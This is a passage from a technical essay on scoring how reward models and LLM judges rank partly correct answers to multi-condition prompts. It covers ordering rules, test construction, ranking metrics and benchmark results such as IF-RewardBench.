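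The usual remedy is a gate, which sets the score to zero when an answer misses an essential condition. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that carry out banking tasks, does this for mandatory requirements and uses a weighted score for the rest. If the hours are essential in the example, D scores zero and the order is A, B, C, E, D, which settles all ten pairs.

If the boiler instructions are essential instead, B, C and E all score zero, so the gate ties three pairs that dominance had ranked. These ties matter most on hard prompts, where every answer may miss an essential condition. With a gate, one wrong verdict on an essential condition can also reduce an answer's score to zero.

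A tester can avoid the ties by comparing answers on the essential conditions first and then on the rest. If the boiler instructions are the only essential condition, the ranking is A, D, B, C, E. *Certifying Priority in Evidence-Based Allocation* (2026) describes a stricter version for ranking applicants, called a lexicographic rule. This rule puts all the criteria in order of priority and decides between two applicants on the first criterion where they differ. With the conditions in their listed order, E beats D because it states the hours, even though D meets two conditions and E only one. A lexicographic rule suits cases where meeting any number of minor conditions could not make up for missing a major one. That is a strong assumption to make about a word limit or a list of floors.

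### All-or-nothing

An all-or-nothing order ranks answers that meet every condition above all others and treats the rest as tied. In the example, it ranks one answer above the other only in the four pairs that include A. The sets from Malik and colleagues, each with one right answer and three wrong ones, follow this order.

Requiring only that a fully correct answer rank above the others suits tasks where an incomplete answer has no value, such as producing a data file that a program will reject if any field is missing. Splitting an "all of the following" condition into its parts doesn't affect the ranking, because an answer meets the whole condition exactly when it meets every part. However, this rule gives no guidance when no answer is fully correct, and it can't detect a model that misorders incomplete answers, such as by ranking E above B. *IF-RewardBench* criticises such tests as "winner-take-all"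 because training also requires a ranking of the other answers.

This table compares the orders that produce scores. The two columns for essential conditions use a gate and then count.

| Answer | Count | Weight of condition 4 doubled | Condition 1 essential | Condition 4 essential | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
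| D | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pairs settled | 9 | 9 | 10 | 7 | 4 |

A rubric can also mix these orders. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) proposes *ProRubric*, which groups criteria into dimensions, gives credit for a dimension only if the answer meets all its criteria, and adds up the dimensions. An answer can't make up for a fault by adding more material within the same dimension, but one dimension can still compensate for another. In the example, if the hours and floors form one dimension and the other two conditions each form their own, D scores 2 and C scores 1, which breaks their tie without anyone setting a weight.

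### Conditions that depend on one another

The orders so far treat conditions as independent, but many prompts link them. In *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition*, Wen, Ke and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark of 1,150 instructions, some of which ask for tasks in sequence or set different requirements for different cases. They check each requirement with a yes-or-no question. An answer that fails one question automatically fails every question that depends on that one.

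Suppose the boiler instructions say "switch it off an hour before the water stops", which is useless without the hours. D then fails condition 4 as well as condition 1, and its pattern changes from 0011 to 0010. B now dominates D, so ranking them no longer depends on which conditions matter more. C also leads D by 2 to 1, and D ties with E.

Wen and colleagues compared their scores with human judgements on 500 pairs of answers. The dependency rule raised agreement from 57.4% to 61.4%, a gain of 20 pairs. A judge that gave each answer a single score from 1 to 10 matched the human judgements on 51.2% of pairs. The gain supports the rule, but the scores still differed from human judgements on nearly two pairs in five, so meeting conditions explains only part of what people prefer.

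The rule can be too harsh, because an answer may lose several points for one mistake. It is fair when the later step is useless without the earlier one, but not when the later step still helps the reader. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) lets basic criteria act as prerequisites for additional ones, but never the reverse, so an answer that misses an optional extra can't lose credit for its main point.

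A conditional requirement may also not apply. If the prompt includes "for a cut of over four hours, say where to collect bottled water" and the cut lasts three hours, the requirement applies to none of the answers. The tester can drop it or count it as met for every answer without changing their order.

How the tester scores an inapplicable condition matters when the answer determines whether the condition applies. Suppose the prompt says "if you mention bottled water, say where to collect it". The first notice doesn't mention bottled water, and the second mentions it and says where to collect it. Both meet two of the three other conditions. If an inapplicable condition counts as met, both notices score 3/4. If the tester divides by only the conditions that apply, the first notice scores 2/3 and the second 3/4, although neither broke the rule. *Bank-World* normalises weights over the criteria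 that apply in each attempt, so it could produce such a gap. Counting the condition as met is safer when the aim is to penalise only violations.

### Near misses and writing quality

A dominance verdict can be doubtful when an answer narrowly misses a condition. Suppose the limit is 80 words, C has 300 and E has 82. Both exceed the limit, so C still dominates E because it names the floors, but a reader could reasonably prefer E because it is much closer to the limit.

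One remedy is to tolerate small errors. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) does this on IFEval, a benchmark of conditions that a program can check, by using a looser measure that doesn't count minor formatting deviations as failures. This helps with trivial slips but only moves the cut-off between passing and failing. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* adds a middle category, partial satisfaction, for scores from 0.5 to just under 1 on a criterion. Lower scores are failures. An answer can partly satisfy one essential criterion and keep its reward, but partly satisfying a second reduces the reward to zero.

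Another option is to apply dominance to degrees, so that one answer ranks higher only if it comes at least as close to meeting every condition and closer on at least one. C and E then become an open pair. Unlike a weighted sum of degrees, this doesn't require deciding how many extra words are as bad as a missing floor number.

Writing quality raises a similar problem. Malik and colleagues say it is "not clear *a priori*" whether a poor answer that satisfies a constraint is better than a good answer that misses it. The choice depends on how the answer will be used. If a program will reject any notice over 80 words, the clumsy notice that fits is better. But if the manager can delete a sentence by hand, the well-written notice that runs over may save more work.

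Malik and colleagues avoid the question by taking all the answers to a prompt from the same model, which keeps their general quality similar. They also remove constraints that make good writing very difficult, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet. Quality can still differ, because a model can write both a good and a poor answer to the same prompt.

*IF-RewardBench* also uses one model per prompt, and then has people check every pair that dominance has ordered. The reviewers remove pairs in which both answers violate a condition but the losing answer violates it less severely, and pairs in which the answers differ greatly in style or quality. Two reviewers had to agree on each pair, so only 71.2% were kept. Dominance on the checklist therefore can't establish the right order unless the answers themselves are also checked.

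### Choosing an order

| Use | Suitable order | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Finding clear errors when the user's priorities are unknown | Dominance | Near misses and differences in writing quality |
| Ranking answers on conditions of similar importance | Count order | Ties, and whether another reasonable split changes the results |
| Ranking answers when the user has stated priorities | Weighted sum | Whether minor conditions can together outweigh a major one |
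| Tasks with safety, legal or technical requirements | Essential conditions first | How to rank answers that all miss an essential condition |
| Tasks where an incomplete answer is useless | All-or-nothing | Whether any answer meets every condition |

A tester can combine dominance with any order based on positive weights, such as count order, by reporting two error rates. The first covers the pairs that dominance settles, where the model's mistakes are errors whatever the tester's priorities. The second covers the remaining pairs, where the model may disagree with the tester only because it weights the conditions differently.

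## Building a test and scoring the ranking

After choosing an order, a tester builds the test in six steps: choose prompts, list the conditions in each, obtain several answers per prompt, label every answer on every condition, derive the pairs that the order ranks, and score the model. A mistake at any step can look like a mistake by the model.

### Prompts and conditions

Testers can reuse prompts from an existing benchmark, collect them from users or write new ones. Reused prompts often come with programs that check the answers, but a reward model may have seen them in training, which inflates its score. For *RewardBench 2*, Malik and colleagues took about 70% of the prompts from people's unpublished conversations with language models and checked that none overlapped with twenty common evaluations. Users' prompts may not set enough conditions for a test, though, and any that testers add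 have to fit the prompt. Malik and colleagues filtered out mismatches, such as a rule about naming variables in a prompt unrelated to code.

Prompts also have to be hard enough to produce partly correct answers. Suppose a language model meets each of four conditions 90% of the time, independently of the others. Out of 32 answers, about 21 will meet all four conditions, nine will miss one and two will miss more than one. The tester needs harder conditions, more conditions or a weaker model to get more answers that miss two or more.

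The tester should check that a single answer can meet all the conditions, and should finalize the list before seeing any scores. Shuffling the conditions avoids the position problem that affected MultiConIR.

### Edited answers and natural samples

A tester can obtain answers by starting with a fully correct one and making it fail the conditions one at a time, as Lu and colleagues did with the documents in MultiConIR. In the water notice example, deleting the sentence about the boiler from answer A gives an answer like B. The tester then knows how the two answers differ and can produce answers at every level, from four conditions met down to none.

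However, an edit usually changes more than one thing. Deleting a sentence also makes the notice shorter, so a reward model that favours longer answers would rank A above B even if the missing instructions did not affect its score. Replacing the sentence with another of equal length avoids that problem but adds irrelevant text, which the model may penalise. An edit can also affect another condition, for example by pushing a 78-word notice over the 80-word limit. The tester therefore has to relabel every condition after each edit.

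Artificial errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), object that artificial errors bias a test towards particular kinds of mistake and don't represent the answers a reward model scores during training. Malik and colleagues' questions on factual accuracy provide some evidence that natural errors are harder to spot. They drew wrong answers from ordinary samples, from models told to insert subtle errors, or from both, and the ordinary errors were the hardest for reward models to detect.

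The alternative is to sample ordinary answers and label them afterwards. These answers contain realistic mistakes, but they also differ in length, tone and accuracy, and any of these may explain why a model scores one above another. The sample may also include few answers at the lower levels.

Asking a language model to write whole answers that meet or miss the conditions combines some strengths and weaknesses of both methods. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs built this way. In each pair, one answer covers a list of things a particular user wants, and the other deliberately avoids them. Human raters scored how well the answers met the user's wishes, and the averages ranged across subject areas from 4.84 to 4.93 out of 5 for the chosen answers and from 1.44 to 1.49 for the rejected ones. They also rated the rejected answers somewhat less helpful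 in general, at 4.30 to 4.55 compared with 4.89 to 4.97 for the chosen ones.

That smaller gap may matter. The best reward model picked the chosen answer in up to 76% of pairs, although it was given only the question and the answers, with no information about the user. Ma and colleagues attribute such results to an overlap between what individual users want and what people want generally. A tester can measure this effect by scoring the same pairs again with the condition deleted from the prompt. If accuracy barely falls, the model was responding to something other than the condition.

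Edited answers are better for finding which condition a model overlooks, because little else differs between them. Natural samples are better for estimating how often the model will make mistakes in use. A test can include both, provided the results for each are reported separately.

### Why answers to one prompt should come from one model

If different language models wrote A and B, a difference in score may reflect the writers rather than the conditions. One model may write better prose. Reward models also tend to favour text from the language model they were built on. Malik and colleagues collected eight language models' answers to 977 prompts and scored them with reward models built on the Tulu, Llama and Qwen families. Each group ranked text from its own family higher than the other groups did. The effect was slight but statistically significant, and it persisted when the researchers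 separated the reward models by training data. A test that took its correct answers from Llama and its incorrect ones from Qwen would therefore favour reward models built on Llama.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) recommends drawing answers from a variety of models, because a reward model encounters varied text in use. A test can do this with one writer per prompt, as long as the writer changes between prompts. The paper also advises minimising every difference between the chosen and rejected answers other than correctness, which is the purpose of keeping the writer the same within a prompt.

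The test answers don't have to come from the model that the developer plans to train. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) compared test sets written by four language models, including the one later optimised. Reward models' accuracy on that model's answers did not consistently predict the outcome of optimisation better than their accuracy on the other models' answers.

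### Labelling each condition

A program can check a word limit or a banned word with little computation and get the same result every time, but it can't reliably determine whether a notice explains what to do about the boiler. Even simple conditions have borderline cases. For instance, whether a notice stays under the word limit can depend on whether the program counts "9am–3pm" as one word or two.

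If a program's counting rule is wrong, it will repeat the error on every answer of the same kind, and adding more answers won't help, so it makes sense to have a person check a sample of the results. Human errors are more scattered, and a second person catches many of them, so it also makes sense to have two people label each condition that depends on meaning.

In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) note that many paid online labellers lack knowledge of the subject or rush to maximise their earnings, and that testing them on questions with known answers takes time and money. They propose estimating each worker's reliability from the worker's own comparisons. Their method covers choices between two items, not labels on conditions. If a program can check some of a test's conditions, those could serve as the questions with known answers.

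Language models can also supply labels. For factual accuracy, Malik and colleagues used GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and discarded the items on which the two disagreed, about 30% of the total. This removes ambiguous items but probably also hard ones. Labelling with a model is also a problem if that model is later a judge in the test, because it is then scored partly against its own labels.

Small labelling error rates add up. A pair of answers to a prompt with four conditions needs eight labels. If each label is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, all eight are right for only 66% of pairs. One wrong label can't reverse a dominance pair, but it can remove a genuine pair or create a false one. For example, if two notices both state the hours and name the floors but exceed the limit, neither should rank higher on these conditions. If a labeller wrongly marks one as under 80 words,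 that notice appears to dominate the other, and the test penalises a model for preferring the other, even though that preference may be reasonable. This is a further reason to have people check the derived pairs, as *IF-RewardBench* did.

### Deriving pairs and scoring the model

From the labels, the tester lists every pair that the chosen order ranks and records which conditions the two answers differ on. Labelling conditions saves work when there are many answers. With 32 answers and four conditions, 128 labels can give up to 409 pairs ranked by count order. At that maximum, the other 87 pairs are ties, because there are only five possible counts, from zero to four.

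The ranked pairs are not independent, because each answer appears in many of them. The tester should average the results within each prompt before averaging across prompts. Otherwise, prompts with many ranked pairs will count for too much. The tester should also treat the prompt as the unit when estimating uncertainty, for example by repeatedly resampling whole prompts.

Having several answers per prompt seems to make a test more informative. Wen, Lou and colleagues trained ten versions of a reward model on data with different proportions of flipped labels. They treated one version as the truth, optimised a language model against another, and measured the loss in performance. For the same total number of answers, adding answers per prompt was generally better than adding prompts. When they fixed the number of human comparisons, the benefit faded quickly for best-of-n selection and largely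 disappeared for Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common training method.

In the same experiment, accuracy predicted the outcome of best-of-n selection better when the test compared middling answers with poorer ones. For PPO, it was a better predictor when the test compared the highest-ranked answers with middling ones. Both results favour testing other pairs as well as the best answer against the worst. However, the set-up was artificial, with a reward model in place of human preferences, and the answers differed in general quality rather than in the number of conditions they met.

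The final step is to run the model. For judges, the tester also has to choose a format. Malik and colleagues had judges both rate each answer from 1 to 10 and pick the best of four, then reported whichever format worked better for each judge. This gives judges a slight advantage, since the better of two uncertain results tends to be too high.

A judge that only compares pairs produces no scores to sort. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) runs a knockout tournament among 32 answers, which takes 31 comparisons instead of the 496 needed to compare every pair. The tournament finds a winner but leaves most of the other answers unranked. Comparing every pair gives more information, although the choices may form a cycle in which no answer comes first. In both formats, the tester should randomise the position of the answers, as Ma and colleagues did, so that a preference for the first position doesn't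 favour the correct ones.

### Two existing designs

The Precise IF (instruction following) set in *RewardBench 2* has 160 prompts. Each combines a user's question with one added constraint, and the answers come from a pool of five strong language models. A program checks whether each answer meets the constraint, then a person checks that meeting it hasn't spoiled the rest of the answer. The reward model scores one answer that meets the constraint and three that don't, and it succeeds if the one that meets the constraint gets the highest score.

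One prompt asks for the root meaning of "politics", with an emoji at the end of every sentence. One rejected answer has emojis only after its last sentence. This is closer to correct than an answer with no emojis, but the benchmark treats all three rejected answers alike. Each prompt has only one checked constraint, so the rejected answers all miss the same condition. The set can therefore test whether a reward model can tell which of several similar answers meets one condition, but not how it ranks an answer that meets two conditions against one that meets three.

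In the results that Malik and colleagues published in 2025, the scalar model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored highest, at 66.3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, scored 61.9%, and guessing would score 25%. (The paper's introduction puts the leading models below 40%, which contradicts its own table.) With 160 prompts, the top score has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way, and the two models differ by seven prompts, so their ranking is uncertain. The results don't cover newer judges.

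Frick and colleagues built a larger set for the benchmark Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). They took prompts from IFEval, whose conditions a program can check, and sampled 32 answers to each prompt from each of four language models. They then selected 128 prompts for each model, 512 in all, although the same prompt can be selected for more than one model. Each answer has a single label, correct or incorrect.

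PPE scores reward models in three ways. The first is a best-of-K curve, which shows how often the highest-scoring answer is correct as the number of answers to choose from rises from 1 to 32. A falling curve means that extra answers give the reward model more chances to pick a bad one that it overrates. The second rescales the scores for each prompt and measures how well they separate correct answers from incorrect ones. The third is accuracy on five pairs per prompt, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, and it also works for judges.

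The best result on these pairs in the 2024 paper was 64%, from InternLM2-7B-Reward. Guessing gives 50%, and a baseline that considers only length reached 52%. Judges did no better than reward models. Claude 3.5 reached 58%, although it led the mathematics set with 86%. These figures aren't comparable with those from Precise IF, because Precise IF involves picking the right answer from four instead of two.

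Like Precise IF, PPE doesn't test the order among partly correct answers. If a prompt sets three conditions, an answer that misses one gets the same label as an answer that misses all three, and no test pair contains two incorrect answers. Frick and colleagues also discarded prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of answers were correct. These prompts were uninformative for their purpose, but they included the hardest ones, where best-of-n selection most often has to choose among partly correct answers. Since the answers are public and a program can check the conditions, a tester could relabel each answer condition by condition and create the missing pairs.

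The water notices show how much a test can miss if it checks only the winner. A model that scores A, E, D, C and B at 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 picks the right winner but gets three of the seven dominance pairs wrong, because it ranks E above both B and C, and C above B.

### Measuring agreement with the order

Suppose instead that a reward model gives the notices these scores:

| Answer | Pattern | Conditions met | Model's score | Model's rank |
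|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1111 | 4 | 2.1 | 2 |
| B | 1110 | 3 | 2.4 | 1 |
| C | 1100 | 2 | 1.0 | 4 |
| D | 0011 | 2 | 1.3 | 3 |
| E | 1000 | 1 | 0.2 | 5 |

**Pairwise accuracy** is the share of ranked pairs in which the better answer gets the higher score. If P is the set of pairs in which answer i should rank above answer j, and s is the model's score, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(i,j)\in P}\mathbf{1}(s_i > s_j)$$

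The model gets six of the seven dominance pairs right (86%) and eight of the nine pairs ranked by count order (89%). In both cases its only error is placing B above A.

**Adjacent win rate** counts only pairs of answers at neighbouring levels. A, B, C and E form a series in which each answer meets one fewer condition than the one before. The model ranks two of the three neighbouring pairs correctly, B over C and C over E, for a rate of 67%.

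**Top-1 accuracy** is the share of prompts on which the best answer scores highest. Here the reward model scores B above A, the best answer, so its accuracy on this prompt is 0. Best-of-n selection would choose B, and residents would get a notice with no instructions for the boiler. The error matters less in GRPO, which reinforces both A and B because they score above the group's mean of 1.4.

**Exact order** requires every ranked pair to be right. The model fails this as well.

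**Kendall's tau-b** compares the number of pairs in the right order, $n_c$, with the number in the wrong order, $n_d$, and adjusts for ties:

$$\tau_b = \frac{n_c - n_d}{\sqrt{(N - t_{\text{ref}})(N - t_{\text{model}})}}$$

N is the total number of pairs, $t_{\text{ref}}$ is the number tied in the reference order and $t_{\text{model}}$ is the number tied in the model's scores. Count order ties C with D, and the model's scores have no ties, so the result is (8 − 1)/√(9 × 10), or 0.74. A value of −1 means complete reversal. A model that ranked all nine untied pairs correctly would reach only 0.95 here unless it also gave C and D equal scores. Testers who don't want to penalise a model for separating tied answers can use pairwise accuracy instead.

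**NDCG** (normalised discounted cumulated gain) comes from information retrieval. It assigns each answer a gain, reduces the gain the further down the model ranks the answer, and divides the total by the best total possible:

$$\text{DCG} = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{g_k}{\log_2(k+1)}, \qquad \text{NDCG} = \frac{\text{DCG}}{\text{ideal DCG}}$$

Here $g_k$ is the gain of the answer in position k. A linear gain is n, the number of conditions the answer meets, so the model's order of B, A, D, C, E has gains of 3, 4, 2, 2 and 1. Its DCG is 7.77 and the ideal is 8.14, which gives an NDCG of 0.95. An exponential gain is $2^n - 1$. A then has a gain of 15 and B only 7, so placing A second lowers the NDCG further, to 0.87.

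### Chance levels, and why NDCG looks so good

A model can pick the wrong answer and still get a near-perfect NDCG of 0.95. This is partly because every notice meets at least one condition, so any order collects most of the available gain. Even the reverse of the right order scores 0.75 with linear gains. The last column of the table gives the average result for a model that ranks the answers at random.

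| Measure | Model's result | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy, dominance | 86% | 50% |
| Pairwise accuracy, count order | 89% | 50% |
| Adjacent win rate, A–B–C–E | 67% | 50% |
| Top-1 accuracy | 0% | 20% |
| Exact order, by count | 0% | 1.7% |
| Kendall's tau-b, count order | 0.74 | 0 |
| NDCG, linear gains | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| NDCG, exponential gains | 0.87 | 0.76 |

The model's score is about 65% of the way from random to perfect with linear gains, and about 46% with exponential gains. The random baseline for NDCG also changes with the answers, so 0.95 on one test may be a weaker result than 0.90 on another. Anyone who reports NDCG should also report the random baseline.

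NDCG also gives little weight to mistakes near the bottom of the list. A model that ranks the notices A, B, C, E, D makes one error by count order, placing E above D. Its tau-b is 0.74, the same as before, but its NDCG is above 0.99 with either set of gains. This weighting suits search, where few users reach the end of the list. GRPO trains on every answer in the group, so pairwise accuracy or tau-b measures the relevant errors better.

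In experiments by Wen, Lou and colleagues with five answers per prompt, Kendall's tau correlated slightly better than NDCG with the performance of the optimised models. The correlations were 0.67 and 0.66 for best-of-n selection, and 0.69 and 0.66 for PPO. The margins of error are large enough that these differences may be due to chance. Accuracy on a single pair per prompt had a lower correlation, 0.64 for both best-of-n and PPO.

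### Ties in the model's scores

Suppose a judge gives notices A through E scores of 9, 9, 7, 6 and 4. It ranks six of the seven dominance pairs correctly and ties the seventh, A and B. Its accuracy is 86% if a tie counts as an error, 93% if a tie earns half a point and 100% if the tester drops tied pairs. A judge that gave every notice a 7 would score 0% under the first rule and 50% under the second. It would have no score under the third, because the tester would drop every pair.

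Ma and colleagues count a tie between scalar scores as an error. Malik and colleagues divide the point, so a correct answer tied for first place earns 0.5 if it ties with one other answer, 0.33 with two, and 0.25 with three. Ties make up about 2% of results in Stanford's item-level record of 188 models on Malik and colleagues' benchmark. The share is probably higher for judges that give ratings, because Malik and colleagues found that these often rate several answers the same. Dividing the point keeps the chance level at 50% for pairs and 25% for sets of four. The share of ties still needs its own column, because a judge that can't separate two answers needs a different remedy from one that ranks them wrongly.

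### How small errors compound

A model can have a fairly high adjacent win rate and still rarely rank a whole series correctly. With ten conditions, a series from ten met to none has ten steps. If the model gets each step right 70% of the time and the steps are independent, it ranks the whole series correctly 2.8% of the time (0.7¹⁰). To do so half the time, it would need to get about 93% of steps right.

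Real steps aren't independent, and errors may cluster in certain prompts. A model that gets every step right on 70% of prompts and every step wrong on the rest also has an adjacent win rate of 70%, but it ranks 70% of the series correctly. A model that gets exactly three of the ten steps wrong on every prompt has the same win rate but never ranks a series correctly. The tester should therefore measure exact order directly rather than calculate it from the win rate.

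A model's accuracy can be much higher over all pairs than over adjacent pairs, because answers several conditions apart are easier to separate. Suppose that each extra condition adds the same amount to the score, and that every score contains independent, normally distributed noise. A model that gets 70% of adjacent pairs right would then get 85% right when the answers are two conditions apart and 94% when they are three apart. Over all 55 pairs in the series, its accuracy would be about 91%. Pairwise accuracy therefore depends heavily on the mix of pairs in the test, and results are comparable only when testers report accuracy separately for each gap.

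## How well reward models and judges rank partly correct answers

*IF-RewardBench* is the closest to the kind of test described in the last section, because it checks how incomplete answers are ranked against each other as well as which answer is ranked first. It has 842 instructions, with an average of 5.4 conditions each, and 6,011 answers. Of the instructions, 393 are single messages and 202 come at the end of a longer conversation. The other 247 include a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that takes priority over the user's messages.

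Programs labelled the conditions that came with checking code, and 22 people labelled the rest. Two people separately judged each answer and agreed on 92% of labels (a kappa of 0.67), and an inspector settled the disagreements. The answers met 74.6% of their conditions. Reviewers then kept 71.2% of the dominance pairs, which left 9,145. The better answer is the longer one in 49% of these pairs, so length doesn't help a model pick it.

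The test scores answers in two ways. In checklist scoring, a judge receives the instruction, one answer and the list of conditions, and marks whether the answer meets each condition. The answer's score is the share of conditions marked as met. In whole-answer scoring, which uses no checklist, a reward model scores each answer, while a general language model compares every pair of answers and a program converts the wins into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. The table gives the average tau-b for each method, with a dash where the paper reports no result.

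| Model | Type | With checklist | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | | 0.755 | – |
| Gemini-3-Pro | general | 0.609 | – |
| Gemini-3-Flash | general | 0.572 | 0.513 |
| GPT-5.1 | general | 0.525 | – |
| GPT-5-mini | general | 0.519 | 0.456 |
| GLM-4.6 | general | 0.422 | 0.270 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | general | 0.395 | 0.288 |
| Qwen-3-32B | general | 0.285 | 0.129 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | general | 0.238 | 0.054 |
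| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | general | 0.089 | 0.000 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | scalar reward model | – | 0.133 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | scalar reward model | – | 0.124 |
| RRM-32B | generative reward model | – | 0.072 |

The best judge still performs well below people. However, the human figure comes from two annotators and an inspector working together, while each judge was scored on its own. The results date from March 2026, and newer judges may do better.

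The paper doesn't explain how its tau-b treats pairs that dominance leaves unordered. A tau-b of 0.133 means that the Skywork model ranks about 57% of the ordered pairs correctly if the calculation leaves the unordered pairs out, or about 59% if it counts them as ties. Either way, the best dedicated reward model is not far above chance. But counting them as ties would limit tau-b to about 0.70 for a model that never ties two answers, because only about half the pairs in a typical set have an order. Scalar scores rarely tie, while checklist scores often do, so the gap between the two columns may be partly due to how tau-b is calculated.

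*IF-RewardBench* concludes that dedicated reward models generalise poorly. They score far below the strongest judges, but the models also differ in size and underlying ability. The scalar reward models score higher than general models from the same family. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scores 0.133, compared with 0.000 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct used as a judge. The 70-billion-parameter reward model scores 0.124, compared with 0.054 for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Training on preferences therefore seems to have helped these models somewhat, but not enough to match a much stronger general model.

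### When a checklist helps

Every general model in the table that was tested both with and without the checklist scores higher with it, and the weaker models gain proportionally more. Removing the checklist lowers Gemini-3-Flash's score by about a tenth, GLM-4.6's by about a third and Qwen-3-32B's by more than half. Results also differ widely between types of instruction, which the averages don't show.

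| Judge | Single message: checklist / whole | Conversation: checklist / whole | System prompt: checklist / whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.561 / 0.589 | 0.599 / 0.460 | 0.555 / 0.489 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.523 / 0.521 | 0.510 / 0.438 | 0.523 / 0.410 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.359 / 0.397 | 0.412 / 0.257 | 0.415 / 0.208 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.429 / 0.359 | 0.428 / 0.263 | 0.409 / 0.189 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.244 / 0.189 | 0.259 / 0.163 | 0.352 / 0.035 |

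On single messages, Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 do slightly better without the checklist, and GPT-5-mini does equally well with or without it. These differences could be due to chance, but they suggest that strong judges can find the conditions in one message without help. The checklist helps them more when the conditions are spread across a conversation or a system prompt.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the checklist, because the judge assesses one answer at a time with the checklist and compares two without it. A fairer experiment would show the same pairs to the same judge with and without the checklist.

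Fifty of the 247 system-prompt instructions come from the IHEval benchmark, in which the system prompt and the user often conflict. In one example, the system prompt requires a single sentence in double quotation marks, and the user asks for at least two sentences in single quotation marks. The benchmark treats the answer that obeys the system prompt as correct. In whole-answer scoring on these instructions, GLM-4.6 (tau-b of −0.568), DeepSeek-V3.2 (−0.474) and the Skywork reward model (−0.489) rank the answers in roughly the reverse of the benchmark's order. Of the 16 models listed, only Gemini-3-Flash (0.161) and GPT-5-mini (0.211) score above zero.

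The judges' instructions may have contributed to this. Judges must decide which assistant "follows the user's instructions better", and the comparison prompt doesn't mention that the system prompt takes priority. In the published examples, the checklist contains only the system prompt's conditions, so a judge with the list doesn't have to resolve the conflict. If every instruction counts equally, leaving out these 50 would raise GLM-4.6's whole-answer score on system prompts from 0.189 to about 0.38, slightly above its score on single messages. Anyone who builds a judge for such prompts should therefore state the order of priority.

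### Missed violations and other error patterns

*IF-RewardBench* scores a judge's verdicts on single conditions with two F1 scores, one for conditions the answer met and one for conditions it missed. Each F1 combines the share of the judge's "met" or "missed" verdicts that are right with the share of met or missed conditions that it correctly identifies. Met conditions are about three times as common as missed ones, so even a poor judge can get a high F1 on them. A judge that marked every condition as met would get about 0.85 on met conditions and zero on missed ones.

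| Judge | F1, met | F1, missed | Violations caught (estimate) | Met conditions wrongly failed (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.923 | 0.744 | 68% | 5% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 60% | 5% |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.880 | 0.531 | 43% | 6% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.853 | 0.336 | 24% | 6% |

The last two columns are rough estimates, calculated from the F1 scores and the overall share of conditions met as if all the verdicts formed a single pool. By these estimates, the judges in the four rows hardly differ in how often they mark a condition as failed when the answer met it. They differ mainly in how many violations they overlook, even though they are instructed to be as strict as possible.

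A judge that misses a violation can score a dominance pair as a tie. For example, if it misses that water notice C violates the length condition, C scores 3 out of 4, the same as B.

Rankings also get worse as an instruction sets more conditions or a conversation reaches four or more turns. Some of this decline would occur even if the judge stayed equally accurate on each condition, because errors in the verdicts add up as labelling errors do. Suppose each verdict is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, and two answers differ on one condition. The judge ranks them correctly 81% of the time if that is the only condition, but only about 66% if there are five.

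MultiConIR lengthened the same query step by step, whereas IF-RewardBench compares different instructions. Instructions with many conditions may also have harder conditions, or answers that are closer in quality. IF-RewardBench therefore shows that judges do worse on such instructions, but not how much of the decline comes from the number of conditions.

Answers from stronger language models are harder to rank, probably because they have fewer faults and differ less from one another. The benchmark relies mostly on weaker models. Small and medium-sized open models wrote the answers to 582 of the 842 instructions, and the four proprietary models to only 107. A developer who trains a strong model can therefore expect a judge to rank that model's answers less accurately than it ranks the benchmark's answers on average.

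Judges' performance also depends on the type of condition. They generally do best on numerical conditions, such as a word limit, and on formats, such as bullet points. They do worst on style, such as magical realism, and on situation, such as answering as Churchill near the end of the Second World War. The researchers compare types using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures agreement from −1 to 1 and allows for met conditions being more common than missed ones.

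The gap between people and models is widest on these conditions, so subjectivity alone doesn't explain the models' poor performance. If the conditions were too vague to judge, people should do about as badly. *IF-RewardBench* suggests that yes-or-no verdicts may not suit such conditions and that finer scales might. This is uncertain, because Zhang and colleagues found that ratings did not reliably improve accuracy.

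Linked conditions are also harder for judges to assess than a plain list. A chained instruction might require the year the Mona Lisa was painted, then its background, then its influence, with separate requirements for each step. A selective instruction might require a description in English if a painting contains an animal and in Chinese if it doesn't. The judge has to determine whether the painting contains an animal before checking the language, and if it gets that wrong, it will mark a correct answer as wrong.

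### What reasoning and repeated votes add

Some judges write out long reasoning before they give a verdict. When the researchers turned this reasoning off, tau-b with the checklist fell from 0.422 to 0.284 for GLM-4.6 and from 0.285 to 0.253 for Qwen-3-32B. In whole-answer scoring, the losses were smaller in absolute terms, from 0.270 to 0.253 for GLM-4.6 and from 0.129 to 0.106 for Qwen-3-32B.

They also asked each judge for several verdicts and kept the majority.

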